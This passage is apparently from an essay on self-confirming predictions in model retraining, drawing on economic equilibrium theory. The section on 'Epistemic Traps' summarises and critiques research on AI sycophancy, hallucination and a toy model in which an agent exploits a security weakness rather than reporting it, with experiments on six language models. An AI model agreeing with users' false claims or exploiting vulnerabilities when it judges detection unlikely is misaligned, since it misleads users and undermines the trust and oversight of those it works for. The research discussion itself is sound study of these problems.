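Beliefs about people can confirm themselves in the same way. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, model two groups of workers who are identical at the start, and employers who decide which workers get a demanding job. Events happen in this order:

1. Workers decide whether to train for the job. Training costs some workers more than others, but the costs are spread in the same way in both groups.
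2. Each worker meets an employer, who sees the worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker has trained.
3. The employer sets a standard for each group. The fewer members of a group the employer believes have trained, the better the result it demands from them.

Workers foresee the standard when they decide whether to train, because it determines how much training would improve their chances. A belief confirms itself if the share of the group that trains is the share that employers assumed:

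π = G(β(z(π))).

Here π is the share of workers that employers believe have trained, z(π) is the standard employers set given that belief, β(z) is a worker's expected gain from training under that standard, and G gives the share of workers whose training costs no more than that gain. The right-hand side plays the same role as T, but takes a belief about workers instead of a prediction of approval.

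In the simplest version of the model, a test has three results: pass, fail and unclear. Suppose 40% of trained workers pass and 60% get an unclear result, while 20% of untrained workers get an unclear result and 80% fail. The job is worth 0.9 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An employer loses three times as much by hiring an untrained worker for the job as it gains by hiring a trained one, so it needs to be at least 75% sure that a worker is trained. When the result is unclear, the employer is that sure only if it believes at least half the group has trained.

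If employers accept unclear results, a trained worker always gets the job and an untrained one gets it 20% of the time. Training adds 80 percentage points to the chance of a job worth 0.9, a gain of 0.72, so 72% of the group trains. That is more than half, so employers are right to accept unclear results. If employers insist on a pass, a trained worker gets the job 40% of the time and an untrained one never does. The gain from training is then 0.36, so only 36% train, and employers are right to insist on a pass. Employers can therefore believe that 72% of one group trains and 36% of the other does, and be correct about both. The belief map jumps from 36% to 72% when the assumed share of trained workers reaches half, which is an extreme case of a slope above 1.

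No employer can fix this alone, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, and one employer's standard has almost no effect on that decision. Both sides would be better off with the higher belief, since workers would get the job more often and employers would have more trained workers to choose from.

#### Why a quota can fail

Coate and Loury then add a quota that requires employers to give the job to the same share of each group. In the example, employers give it to 77.6% of the favoured group, made up of the 72% who have trained and a fifth of the rest. If the other group makes up less than about 15% of workers, the cheapest way to comply is to keep the same standard for the favoured group and give the job to more of the other group, including many who fail the test.

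But workers who may get the job even if they fail have less reason to train. At first, employers have to hire about 56% of the minority workers who fail, and the share of the minority that trains drops from 36% to 31.5%. To keep meeting the quota, employers then have to hire even more workers who fail, and the share that trains keeps falling until it settles at 28%. Both groups now get the job equally often, but employers still believe, correctly, that the minority is less likely to have trained, and the gap in training is wider than it was before the quota. If the government removed the quota, employers would go back to insisting on a pass. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium.

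They also find conditions under which a quota must eliminate the stereotype. Roughly, this happens if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even when the incentive is strongest. They generally favour paying workers who get the job over paying employers to hire them, because a payment to workers strengthens the incentive to train, whatever standard employers set. The exception is a group from which employers hire nobody, because a payment for getting the job can't motivate workers who think they have no chance of getting it. A quota may then be the only policy that helps.

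The model keeps wages fixed, but the discriminatory outcome could disappear if workers could post a bond, which they would lose if they turned out to be unqualified. In a laboratory experiment, reported in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) induced this kind of discrimination between firms and workers, then paid firms subsidies for hiring workers from the disadvantaged group. Subsidies of different sizes and durations had nearly the same effect, and practically eliminated discrimination while firms were receiving them.

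#### How far raters resemble workers

The basic loop is the same in both cases, and its result is easy to mistake for a fact about the people themselves. Coate and Loury point out that employers may attribute the difference to the group's inherent limits. Similarly, a developer who sees 83% approval could conclude that users like having their old files deleted.

However, an employer's belief changes how many workers have useful skills, whereas the assistant's habit changes only whether raters approve of deletion. Workers also respond to the standard they expect to face, while raters respond to what the assistant has already done. A quota can therefore backfire, because being more lenient towards workers can make them train less. In the file example, deleting less often always lowers approval of deletion, so a developer who forced the assistant to delete rarely would weaken the custom that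 supports the high fixed point, though this might also push approval below the independent rate.

The developer of a widely used assistant also has more power than any one employer in the model, because its choices affect the habits that all its raters see. Coate and Loury note that a single employer that dealt with its own workers and understood the situation would try different standards to test its beliefs. The developer could experiment with the assistant's conduct in the same way.

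### Irrelevant signals

If several predictions can come true, something irrelevant may determine which of them does. In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Cass and Shell (1983) asked whether a random event that changes nobody's tastes or possessions can still affect who gets what in an economy of fully rational people. They called such an event a sunspot to make fun of the economist William Stanley Jevons, who had seriously tried to explain business cycles by real sunspots (Shell 2007, *Sunspot Equilibrium*).

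In their model, sunspots don't matter if everyone agrees on the odds and can trade insurance against them in advance. But some people are born after the sunspots have appeared, too late to buy insurance. Prices can then depend on whether there were sunspots, just because everyone expects them to. The simplest examples are lotteries over equilibria that would exist even without sunspots. Around the same time, Costas Azariadis (1981) found similar results in a more conventional macroeconomic model. Economists have since applied the idea to many other cases, including bank runs. Evans and Honkapohja, in *Learning in Macroeconomics*, describe the sunspot as a coordinating device, since the economy can come to depend on it if people's expectations do.

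In the file example, the irrelevant signal could be a user's choice of a dark or light colour theme. Suppose the approval model predicts 0.826 for users of the dark theme and 0.064 for everyone else, and each user sees only what the assistant does on their own machine. Both predictions come true, although 30% of each group would independently approve of deletion. Someone who analysed the ratings would find that the theme predicts approval extremely well, and might wrongly attribute this to the kind of people who choose the dark theme. Retraining would keep the theme as a feature because it does predict approval in the data.

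This works only if the two groups have separate experiences. If they were equally large and everyone saw the assistant's conduct on all machines, the overall deletion rate would be about 44.5%. Approval would then be about 37% in both groups, and neither prediction would come true. The map T must also have several fixed points, because each group's prediction must be one of them. Other models don't always have this second requirement. Cass and Shell construct an economy that has only one equilibrium when people ignore sunspots and at least one more when people take them into account. Shell stresses that sunspot equilibria are typically not just lotteries over the ordinary ones.

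People follow irrelevant signals in the laboratory, at least after some training. In *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2018) put 72 participants into groups of six, each of whom ran a simulated firm. In each of 50 periods, participants forecast how many workers the other firms would employ on average, and the software set their own firm's employment based on the forecast. Firms became more productive when others employed more, which gave the economy steady states at 6.25, 12.54 and 16 workers. The best response rose from 6.25 to 16 as expected employment rose from 11.5 to 13, so the slope of the best-response curve was far above 1 in that range.

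Before each forecast, participants saw an on-screen announcement that either high or low employment was forecast for the period. The instructions explained that the announcements were random and that the experimenters knew no more than the participants about what would happen. Even so, employment mostly followed the announcements in nine of the twelve sessions. Of the other three, two seemed to settle at the low steady state and one at the high one. In half of the sessions, participants earned their firm's profits, which were 8 per period in the high state and 3.125 in the low one. Four of those six groups still moved down when the announcement was low.

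In six practice periods, the experimenters secretly set the other firms' employment to match the announcements, so every participant had seen the announcements come true before the experiment began. An approval model could get a similar start from a chance pattern in its first batch of ratings.

### When output and tastes change together

The file example has one action and a fixed independent rate. Wei and colleagues model a loop of generated output and shifting tastes, in which many possible outputs, or items, compete for a share of the total and users' tastes have no fixed component. Each item x has a list of features φ(x), and a list w of the same length describes users' current tastes. An item's reward, from −1 to 1, measures how well its features match those tastes. Users pick each candidate with probability proportional to exp(τ × reward), where a larger τ means they choose the best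 match more consistently.

Let pₜ(x) be the share of item x in the model's output in round t. The output and the tastes then change as follows:

pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η) · R(x) + η · pₜ(x) · Hₜ(x)

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) · wₜ + β · (average features of the new output)

Hₜ(x) is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower the share of x. R(x) is the share of x in a fixed set of reference data, such as real photographs. The developer chooses η, the weight that training gives to users' picks rather than reference data. β is the speed at which tastes follow the output.

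If η = 1, the developer trains only on users' picks, and small advantages accumulate. Suppose two items each make up half the output, users always see two candidates, and those who see one of each pick the first item 60% of the time. A quarter of the pairs contain only the first item and half contain one of each, so the first item's share of the picks is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55. After another round its share is about 0.60, and users' tastes have also moved towards it.

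Wei and colleagues prove that each item has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that item and users' tastes match it exactly, so ten items give at least ten equilibria. If two items share no features and users like both equally, an even mixture of them is also an equilibrium, but any small lead for one would grow. This mixture resembles the middle fixed point in the file example.

The proof that an item will take over applies only if the item starts with a very large lead. When the items have no features in common, that item must already make up more than 87.5% of the output, and users' tastes must already be close to it. The proof doesn't show that an item with a slight lead will win, although the simulations suggest much smaller advantages can be enough.

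#### Adding reference data

Reference data pull the output back towards the same mixture in every round. If they have enough weight, only one equilibrium remains, and the system reaches it from any starting point. Wei and colleagues prove this when

η(L₁ + 2L₂) < 1, where L₁ = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L₂ = 2τe^(4τ).

L₁ limits how much a change in the current output can affect the next round's picks, and L₂ does the same for a change in tastes. The condition makes any two states of the system move closer together each round, much as a slope between −1 and 1 does for a single approval rate.

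This condition is extremely strict. Even as τ approaches zero, when users choose almost at random, their picks must have less than a sixth of the weight. At τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, their share must be less than about one part in ten billion. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these constants describe the worst case and that a much larger share of picks may be safe, so their experiments are the better guide to how much reference data a developer needs.

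#### Images and text

The main experiments used an image generator and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. In each of 20 rounds, the generator produced 10,000 images, simulated users (represented by a formula) selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the generator further on 5,000 images. When they trained it only on selected images and the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%. When the users initially preferred cats, cats became the dominant class. When 90% of the training images came from CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of each class, the classes kept nearly equal shares whether the users initially preferred aeroplanes or cats.

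Wei and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a text generator, on news articles in four categories. They report that their image and text experiments agree with their theory.

The image results are clear evidence that selection can eliminate variety, but weaker evidence about tastes that change. In the aeroplane run, the simulated users wanted only aeroplanes from the start, so the model adapted to the users rather than the users to the model. Tastes also changed slowly, because with β = 0.01 a starting preference keeps about 82% of its weight after 20 rounds. The two sets of users therefore still had very different tastes when the runs with reference data ended, and the output stayed similar mainly because of the reference data.

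The quality of a single equilibrium also depends on the reference data that produce it. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output, and assumed that pictures of these classes cost more to collect. When evenly balanced reference data made up half of the training set, all four classes fell short, with shares between 5.9% and 7.7%. Raising the reference share to 80% kept them all above 9% but increased the cost from 41,000 to 65,600 units. A reference set designed to favour the four classes, making up only a third of the training data, kept them between 8.4% and 11.3% at a cost of about 44,000.

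## Beliefs that survive because the agent never tests them

In the cases so far, bad predictions lasted because acting on them changed what people approved of. A false prediction can also last when people's opinions never change, because an agent usually gets ratings only for the actions it takes.

Suppose an assistant often receives unclear requests, and can either guess what the user wants or ask a question first. Users approve of 60% of its guesses. They would approve of 80% of its questions, regardless of what it predicts or how often it asks. The assistant correctly predicts 60% approval for guesses, but it starts out predicting only 40% for questions. It always takes the action with the higher prediction, so it guesses every time. Retraining never changes its prediction for questions, because there are no questions for users to rate.

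The response map for questions is flat, with T(a) = 0.80 for every a, so the prediction of 0.40 isn't a fixed point. It would soon fail if the assistant asked anything. In the file example, by contrast, the assistant acts on its prediction of 0.826 most of the time, and the ratings keep matching it.

Mistaken beliefs that last in this way tend to be pessimistic, because an assistant that overestimated approval of its questions would ask some, get poor ratings and lower its prediction until guessing looked better. Bad luck can also create pessimism. Suppose users have approved of two of an assistant's three questions, so it predicts 67% approval and keeps asking. If the next user disapproves, which has a 20% chance of happening, the prediction falls to 50%. That is below the 60% for guesses, so the assistant never asks again.

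### Self-confirming equilibrium

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a self-confirming equilibrium as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when all the players follow their strategies. Beliefs about situations that never arise can be false, because no player ever sees anything that contradicts them. A Nash equilibrium requires those beliefs to be correct too.

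For a single agent, let Q(y|x) be the true probability of feedback y after action x, and let Q̂(y|x) be the probability the agent assigns to it. The agent is in a self-confirming equilibrium if every action x it takes is optimal given Q̂, and if Q̂(y|x) = Q(y|x) for each of those actions. The assistant that never asks meets both conditions. Its false belief is about an action it doesn't take, so the second condition doesn't apply to that belief.

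The natural way to correct such a belief is to explore, sometimes taking an action that doesn't look best in order to learn about it. Suppose the assistant asks a question on a random 5% of requests, and its initial prediction of 40% approval carries as much weight as ten earlier ratings, four of them approvals. It will take about 200 requests to ask ten questions. If users approve of eight of them, the prediction rises to (4 + 8)/(10 + 10), or 60%. Asking then looks as good as guessing, and further questions will probably make it look better.

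The assistant expects to lose only 0.2 approvals each time it explores by asking. The expected loss would be much larger if the untested action might destroy somebody's files, and an agent that knows this may reasonably decide not to test it. Exploration can correct a false belief only if the agent is able to represent the truth. This assistant is able to, because it keeps a separate estimate for each action and either estimate can take any value.

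### When the agent's model excludes the truth

*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) distinguishes beliefs that are false because the agent lacks data from beliefs that are false because none of the models the agent can consider is true. In the second case, which economists call misspecification, the agent's best explanation of even the actions it takes every day may be wrong.

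Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) defines an equilibrium for such agents. Let θ stand for one version of the agent's model, which gives feedback y after action x a probability of Q_θ(y|x). Let σ(x) be the share of occasions on which the agent takes action x. The misfit of θ is

K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) · Σ_y Q(y|x) · ln[Q(y|x) / Q_θ(y|x)].

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a model predicts the feedback to one action. It is zero if the model gives exactly the true probabilities. If users approve of an action 60% of the time, a model that predicts 50% has a divergence of about 0.02, and one that predicts 90% has a divergence of about 0.31. The outer sum averages this over actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one.

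A strategy σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief for which two things hold:

1. Every action that the agent takes is optimal given the belief.
2. The belief gives weight only to values of θ that make K(σ, θ) as small as possible.

The second condition comes from Bayesian learning. Each new observation multiplies the weight of every θ by the probability of that observation under θ, so versions that fit worse lose weight exponentially. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. If the true model is among the candidates, the equilibrium is also self-confirming, because the smallest misfit is zero and so the agent is right about the consequences of every action it takes. If the true model is missing, the agent can be wrong even about the consequences of actions it takes all the time.

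Suppose an instructor praises students after good performances and criticises them after bad ones, but each performance is pure luck. An unusually good performance is usually followed by a worse one, and an unusually bad one by a better one. If the instructor's model does not account for this effect of luck, the instructor will conclude that criticism helps and praise does harm, and more teaching of the same kind will strengthen that belief. If the instructor instead tossed a coin to decide between praise and criticism, the average change after each would be zero. Random tests can therefore sometimes correct a belief even when the model behind it is wrong.

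Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price only 20. The monopolist believes that sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, both outside those ranges.

If the monopolist always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. That model predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so the monopolist switches to 10. But if it always charges 10, every best-fitting model predicts revenue of at least 53 at a price of 2, so it switches back. The only Berk–Nash equilibrium is a mixture in which it charges 10 one time in 36. Even though it keeps testing that price, it expects to sell 6.7 units there, more than three times the 2 it sells on average.

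*Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) offers a broader concept that also covers agents that never settle on one action. A set of actions is self-justified if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the results of actions in the set. The largest such set contains every action that a learner keeps returning to. For the monopolist, this set contains both prices. If the largest set contains only one action, the learner must eventually settle on it. But an action in the set may not last, so membership shows only that the theory can't rule it out.

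### A government that learns the Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is the tendency of unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. A government that misunderstands this relationship can end up with inflation that brings it no benefit. QuantEcon's online lecture *Adaptive Agents in an Overlapping Generations Monetary Economy* includes a worked version of a model that Christopher Sims introduced in 1988 and Thomas Sargent later used to explain how the United States brought inflation down in the early 1980s.

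In the model, only surprise inflation affects unemployment:

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation) + random shock.

The public expects whatever inflation the government is aiming for, and actual inflation differs from this target by a small random amount. The government doesn't know the true equation. It believes unemployment depends on the level of inflation, fits a straight line to past data, and chooses the target it thinks will minimise unemployment² + inflation².

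Suppose the target has been zero for a long time. When inflation happens to be a point higher than expected, unemployment is a point lower, so the fitted line is unemployment = 5 − inflation. According to this line, the best target is 2.5, because it would also reduce unemployment to 2.5. The government adopts it, the public comes to expect it, and unemployment stays at 5 on average. The line fitted to the new data is unemployment = 7.5 − inflation, and the best target becomes 3.75. In general, a target of g leads to a new target of (5 + g)/2, so only a target of 5 stays unchanged.

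With a target of 5, the government predicts 5% unemployment and gets it. It also believes that zero inflation would raise unemployment to 10%. But unemployment would still be 5% if the public expected zero inflation, so the government accepts inflation that brings no benefit. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such false beliefs about untried actions "superstitions". They argue that a superstition also underlies Robert Lucas's warning that relationships economists estimate under one policy may break down under another.

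Random experiments wouldn't help this government. If it secretly aimed for zero in a few randomly chosen periods while the public still expected 5, unemployment in those periods would average 5 − (0 − 5) = 10, as the government feared. Only a cut that the public expects can reveal the mistake. The same is true of an assistant whose raters are used to its habits, because one unusual action shows how they react to a surprise, not how they would feel about the action if it became normal.

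Even a government that learns that only surprises matter won't choose zero inflation unless it also understands that its own policy shapes the public's expectations. In a similar model, Esponda and Pouzo show that the equilibrium is the same whether or not the government knows that only surprises matter, provided it takes the public's expectations as given.

#### Escapes from high inflation

If the government weights all past data equally, its target approaches 5 in the long run. It might instead give more weight to recent data if it suspected that the economy was changing. In QuantEcon's simulation of this case, observations lose 2% of their weight each period, so they count for half as much after about 34 periods. Over 40,000 periods, the target repeatedly falls towards zero and then climbs, usually falling again before it reaches 5.

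Inflation starts to fall when, by chance, unemployment seems not to respond to it for a while. The fitted line becomes flatter, so the government lowers its inflation target a little. The public expects the change, and unemployment doesn't rise. This flattens the line further, and the government lowers the target again. Once inflation is low and steady, only surprises move it, so the old slope reappears in the data and the target starts to rise.

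During a fall, the government is in effect running the right experiment, because the public expects the change in policy. But the straight line it fits can't represent the fact that surprise inflation matters and expected inflation doesn't. The government can only move between the two impressions, and it loses what it learned as it forgets old data. In Sims's own version, where the government allowed for drifting coefficients in a different way, inflation stayed near zero most of the time in some simulated histories.

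### Sycophancy as the best fit of a bad model

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies Berk–Nash equilibrium to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. The agent in the paper can agree with a user's mistake or correct it. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. In the agent's model, which has only one adjustable number, θ, users approve of agreement with probability θ and of correction with probability 1 − θ. Any evidence that users approve of agreement therefore also counts as evidence that they don't approve of correction.

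If the agent agrees on a share π of occasions, the value of θ that fits best is

θ* = π · p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H).

θ* is the share of the agent's experience made up of approved agreements and rejected corrections. The agent prefers to agree if θ* is above 0.5 and to correct if it is below. The following four pairs of approval rates are examples of what can happen.

| Approval of agreement | Approval of correction | θ* if it always agrees | θ* if it always corrects | Result |
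|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.20 | It learns to correct |
| 80% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.70 | It learns to agree |
| 60% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.10 | It keeps doing whichever it started with |
| 20% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.60 | Neither habit lasts |

With approval rates of 60% for agreement and 90% for corrections, sycophancy is a stable bad equilibrium. An agent that has always agreed sees 60% approval, infers that corrections would get 40%, and continues to agree. With rates of 20% for agreement and 40% for corrections, each habit produces data that favour the other, which Xu and colleagues call a 2-cycle. The agent need not alternate at every step. If it fitted θ to its entire history, it would end up agreeing about a quarter of the time, because θ* is exactly 0.5 at that frequency.

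An agent that knew both approval rates would correct users whenever p_H exceeded p_S. In the one-number model, correction is guaranteed only if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below 0.5. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers can't prevent sycophancy just by rewarding honesty more than agreement, and must also make sure that agreement usually fails to win approval.

A little exploration doesn't free the agent from the bad equilibrium. Suppose users approve 60% of the time when it agrees and 90% of the time when it corrects them, and it corrects them at random 5% of the time. Then θ* = 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575, so it still prefers to agree, even though it observes that 90% of its corrections succeed. An agent with a separate estimate for each action would soon switch to correcting. The one-number agent switches only if it corrects more than 20% of the time. If it tried both actions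 equally often, θ* would be above 0.5 exactly when p_S was greater than p_H, so it would rank the actions correctly despite its bad model.

The cutoff of 0.5 comes from assuming that the two approval rates add up to 1. That assumption is wrong if users rate each answer separately, but right if they compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one and pick the better. One of the two must win, so p_S = 1 − p_H, and the last two rows of the table can't occur. Since developers usually train reward models on comparisons, the trap seems more relevant to systems that learn from ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs up or down.

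Xu and colleagues use the same equations for hallucination, with fluent falsehoods in place of agreement and accurate answers in place of corrections. Their model of deception is different. An agent can exploit a security weakness, which earns 100 points if it succeeds and loses 100 if somebody catches it, or report the weakness for a certain 10 points. Exploiting is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. The agent can only believe values within a fixed range:

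- If the whole range is below 45%, the agent always exploits, however often it gets caught.
- If the whole range is above 45%, it always reports.
- If the range includes values on both sides, it may report forever without learning the true risk, which is a self-confirming equilibrium.

In the third case, exploiting is also rationalizable, and Xu and colleagues describe the agent's good behaviour as brittle. That description seems too strong when the true risk is above 45%, because an agent that kept exploiting and remembered the results would learn the risk and stop.

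### Experiments on six language models

Xu and colleagues tested both theories on six models from 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano. They report more than 30,000 trials and 1.5 million interactions in total.

In the sycophancy experiment, a simulated user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose between "AGREE" and "CORRECT". It then received a score of 1 with probability equal to that action's approval rate, and 0 otherwise. The experiment covered a 10 by 10 grid of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 steps for each combination. At each step, the prompt showed the model its ten most recent choices and scores. The researchers measured how often the model agreed near the end of the run, and how often it switched actions.

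The results broadly followed the four cases. When only corrections usually succeeded, all six models had a median agreement rate close to zero. When only agreement usually succeeded, they agreed nearly all the time. When both usually succeeded, the results varied widely, and Xu and colleagues report that models often got stuck on agreeing. When both usually failed, the models switched most often.

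The researchers say their experiments provide evidence that "definitively rules out standard equilibrium models". The results do rule out an agent that knows both approval rates from the start, but they don't show that the tested models confuse approval of agreement with disapproval of correction. Suppose a model kept a separate approval rate for each action, based on the last ten steps, and assumed 50% for any action it hadn't tried recently. It would stay with an action that succeeded more than half the time and leave one that didn't, which would produce the same four regions. When both actions usually failed, it would keep switching because old failures drop out of the prompt. This model can represent the true approval rates, but it has a short memory and doesn't explore.

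A better test would show the models a history for which the two explanations predict different choices. Suppose a model received approval six of the nine times it agreed and the one time it corrected. The one-number agent has θ* = 0.6 and agrees again. An agent with separate estimates compares a 67% approval rate for agreeing with 100% for correcting, and would lean towards correcting. The published results can't distinguish the two explanations, because they show how often models agreed or switched, not how they responded to particular histories.

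The experiment also differs from training because the models learned only from the text in their prompts, and nobody changed their weights. Xu and colleagues defend this by citing research that treats learning from a prompt as a form of Bayesian inference, but a reward model that developers retrain on millions of ratings may behave differently. The prompt also told the models to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at what actually gets rewarded, so agreeing was the correct way to follow the instructions where agreement had the higher approval rate.

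The deception experiment is even weaker evidence about beliefs, because the prompts told the models what to believe. Xu and colleagues varied the true risk from 0% to 100% in ten-point increments, again with 50 steps and ten runs for each setting. They told one group of agents that the risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". These agents exploited the weakness almost every time, even when detection was certain. Another group was told that the risk was above 90% and that safety was their highest priority, and these agents almost never exploited it, even when there was no risk. The simplest explanation for both results is that the models followed their instructions.

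The researchers told a third group to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. These agents exploited less as the true risk rose, but often didn't stop completely when the risk was above 45%. Short memory could explain this too, since an agent that had reported ten times in a row would have no record of exploiting left in its prompt.

Xu and colleagues recommend building pessimism into AI systems so that a system can't form a belief optimistic enough to justify a dangerous action. This could make sense for actions that developers already know are dangerous, where even one test might do serious harm. For other actions, it would create the same problem as in the case of the assistant that never asks questions, and the problem would be permanent because no number of good ratings could change the system's belief.

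## Which prediction retraining settles on

Three predictions can come true for the assistant that deletes files, and ordinary retraining doesn't compare them. Each round, the developer fits the model to new ratings as if the model hadn't influenced them. A learner that accounted for its own influence could choose among the three predictions. With ordinary retraining, the prediction the model ends up with depends on where it starts and how the developer updates it.

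The simplest rule is full retraining, which replaces the old prediction with the latest approval rate, so that a′ = T(a). Two starting predictions that differ by only five points end up far apart:

| Rounds of retraining | Start at 0.55 | Start at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.614 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.633 |
| 4 | 0.453 | 0.691 |
| 6 | 0.286 | 0.761 |
| 8 | 0.093 | 0.806 |
| 10 | 0.064 | 0.821 |
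| In the long run | 0.064 | 0.826 |

A fixed point's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. The middle fixed point, 0.570, divides the two basins. Retraining leads to 0.064 from any starting point below 0.570 and to 0.826 from any starting point above it. Retraining can't cross 0.570 because T is strictly increasing, so a prediction below 0.570 results in approval below T(0.570), which is 0.570.

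Even if the model's prediction starts at the independent rate, 0.30, it falls to 0.064 with retraining. It reaches the bad equilibrium at 0.826 only if it starts above 0.570, which could happen if the model's first ratings came from users of an older product that deleted files by default.

Near the boundary, chance can determine which basin the next prediction falls in. Suppose the model predicts 0.60 and the developer collects 100 ratings per round. Expected approval is 61.4%, but about one batch in five would have 57 or fewer approvals, which puts the next prediction in the lower basin. With 1,000 ratings per round, this would happen in about one batch in 400. Very small batches could even dislodge a prediction that had settled at 0.826, since about one in fifty batches of ten ratings would contain five or fewer approvals.

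### E-stability and the size of the steps

Economists faced the same question about expectations of prices and inflation. Their usual test is expectational stability, or E-stability, which Evans and McGough (2020), in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*, define with a differential equation. For a single approval rate, it is

da/dt = T(a) − a.

The prediction moves gradually towards the approval it causes, and t is notional time, not a count of days or rounds. A fixed point is E-stable if the prediction returns to it after a small disturbance, which happens when the slope of T there is below 1. If the prediction is one point above the fixed point and the slope is 0.45, approval is only 0.45 points above it, so the prediction comes back down. If the slope is 1.51, approval is 1.51 points above it, so the prediction moves further away. In the file example, 0.064 and 0.826 are therefore E-stable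 and 0.570 isn't.

Full retraining and E-stability are the two ends of a range of rules. Let h be the fraction of the gap between prediction and approval that the developer closes in each round:

a′ = a + h(T(a) − a).

Full retraining has h = 1, and the differential equation describes the limit as h approaches 0. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the error by 1 − h + h × slope. With full retraining, errors shrink only if the slope is between −1 and 1, but with small enough steps they shrink for any slope below 1, even a steeply negative one.

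Suppose raters use the pair rule but resent whatever the assistant usually does, so that two remembered deletions make them disapprove and two cases of restraint make them approve. The only fixed point is then about 0.485, where the slope is about −1.6. Starting from 0.80, full retraining gives predictions of 0.107, 0.849, 0.085 and 0.853, and eventually alternates between about 0.083 and 0.854. If the developer instead moves the prediction only halfway to the fully retrained value each time, the predictions are 0.454, 0.494, 0.482 and 0.485, which approach the fixed point.

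Smaller steps stop the oscillation but don't move the fixed point, because the prediction stops changing only when T(a) = a, whatever the step size h. Changing the fixed point requires a different method, such as the regularised retraining that Moritz Hardt has analysed. Small steps also leave the basins in the original file example unchanged. A prediction that starts at 0.55 still falls to 0.064, only more slowly.

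The prediction can fall very slowly. Suppose the developer refits the model to all past ratings, weighting every round equally and counting the starting prediction as one round. The step is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, and so on. A prediction that started at 0.55 would still be about 0.51 after twelve rounds, and it would need more than 2,000 rounds to fall below 0.10, compared with eight under full retraining. A developer who saw so little movement could easily think the prediction had settled.

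Economists have proved that E-stability correctly predicts whether this kind of averaging converges in a standard model of a market. Producers decide how much to supply before they know the price, so a higher expected price leads to more supply and a lower actual price. They forecast by least squares, fitting a line to all past data. Evans and McGough report that their forecasts converge to the correct ones with probability 1 if the slope from expected to actual price is below 1, and with probability 0 if it is above 1. The slope is negative in an ordinary market, so learning always succeeds there, however strongly producers react. Evans (2011), in *Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes E-stability from iterative E-stability, which requires that applying T repeatedly leads to the fixed point. Full retraining has to pass this stricter test.

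If producers always give the latest data the same small weight, their forecasts keep fluctuating around the E-stable point. Evans and McGough say this weight is typically 1% to 5% in models of quarterly data.

Older data can also help retraining converge. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, study methods that train on data from several earlier versions of a model as well as the latest one. They prove that these methods reach a stable model in a broader class of problems than plain retraining does, and observe faster convergence on several benchmarks.

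### When convergence is guaranteed

The file example has a known response map with one input. For models with many parameters, the main guarantee comes from a theorem that Juan Perdomo and three colleagues proved in 2020, in the paper *Performative Prediction*, which introduced the field's framework. It uses three numbers:

- ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
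- β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss, or how sharply it must rise on either side of its best fit.

If the developer retrains two different models, θ and θ′, on the data that each one produces, the distance between the new models is at most εβ/γ times the distance between the old ones. This ratio is ρ, the measure of influence in the hardness results. If it is below 1, every round brings any two models closer together, which is why retraining converges to a single stable model from any start. To get within a distance δ of that model, retraining needs no more than about

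ln(starting distance / δ) / (1 − ρ)

rounds.

When the model predicts a single approval rate under squared error, β and γ are equal, so ρ depends only on how steeply T rises or falls. For the raters who recall a single past occasion, ρ is 0.8 and the only fixed point is 0.30. Starting from a prediction of 0.60, the distance to the fixed point shrinks by a fifth each round and falls below one percentage point after 16 rounds, compared with the 17 given by the formula.

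The theorem needs all three assumptions. The same paper constructs cases in which retraining never converges because the loss isn't smooth, the loss has no curvature, or the ratio is 1 or more. In one of these cases, retraining fails to converge however weakly the prediction influences the outcome. The model picks a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome y is a tiny positive multiple of θ, and the loss is proportional to yθ. This loss is a straight line in θ, so the best fit is at one end of the range. After θ = 1, the best fit is −1, and after −1 it is 1, so retraining alternates between them forever. Squared error avoids this because its best fit moves only as far as the average outcome does.

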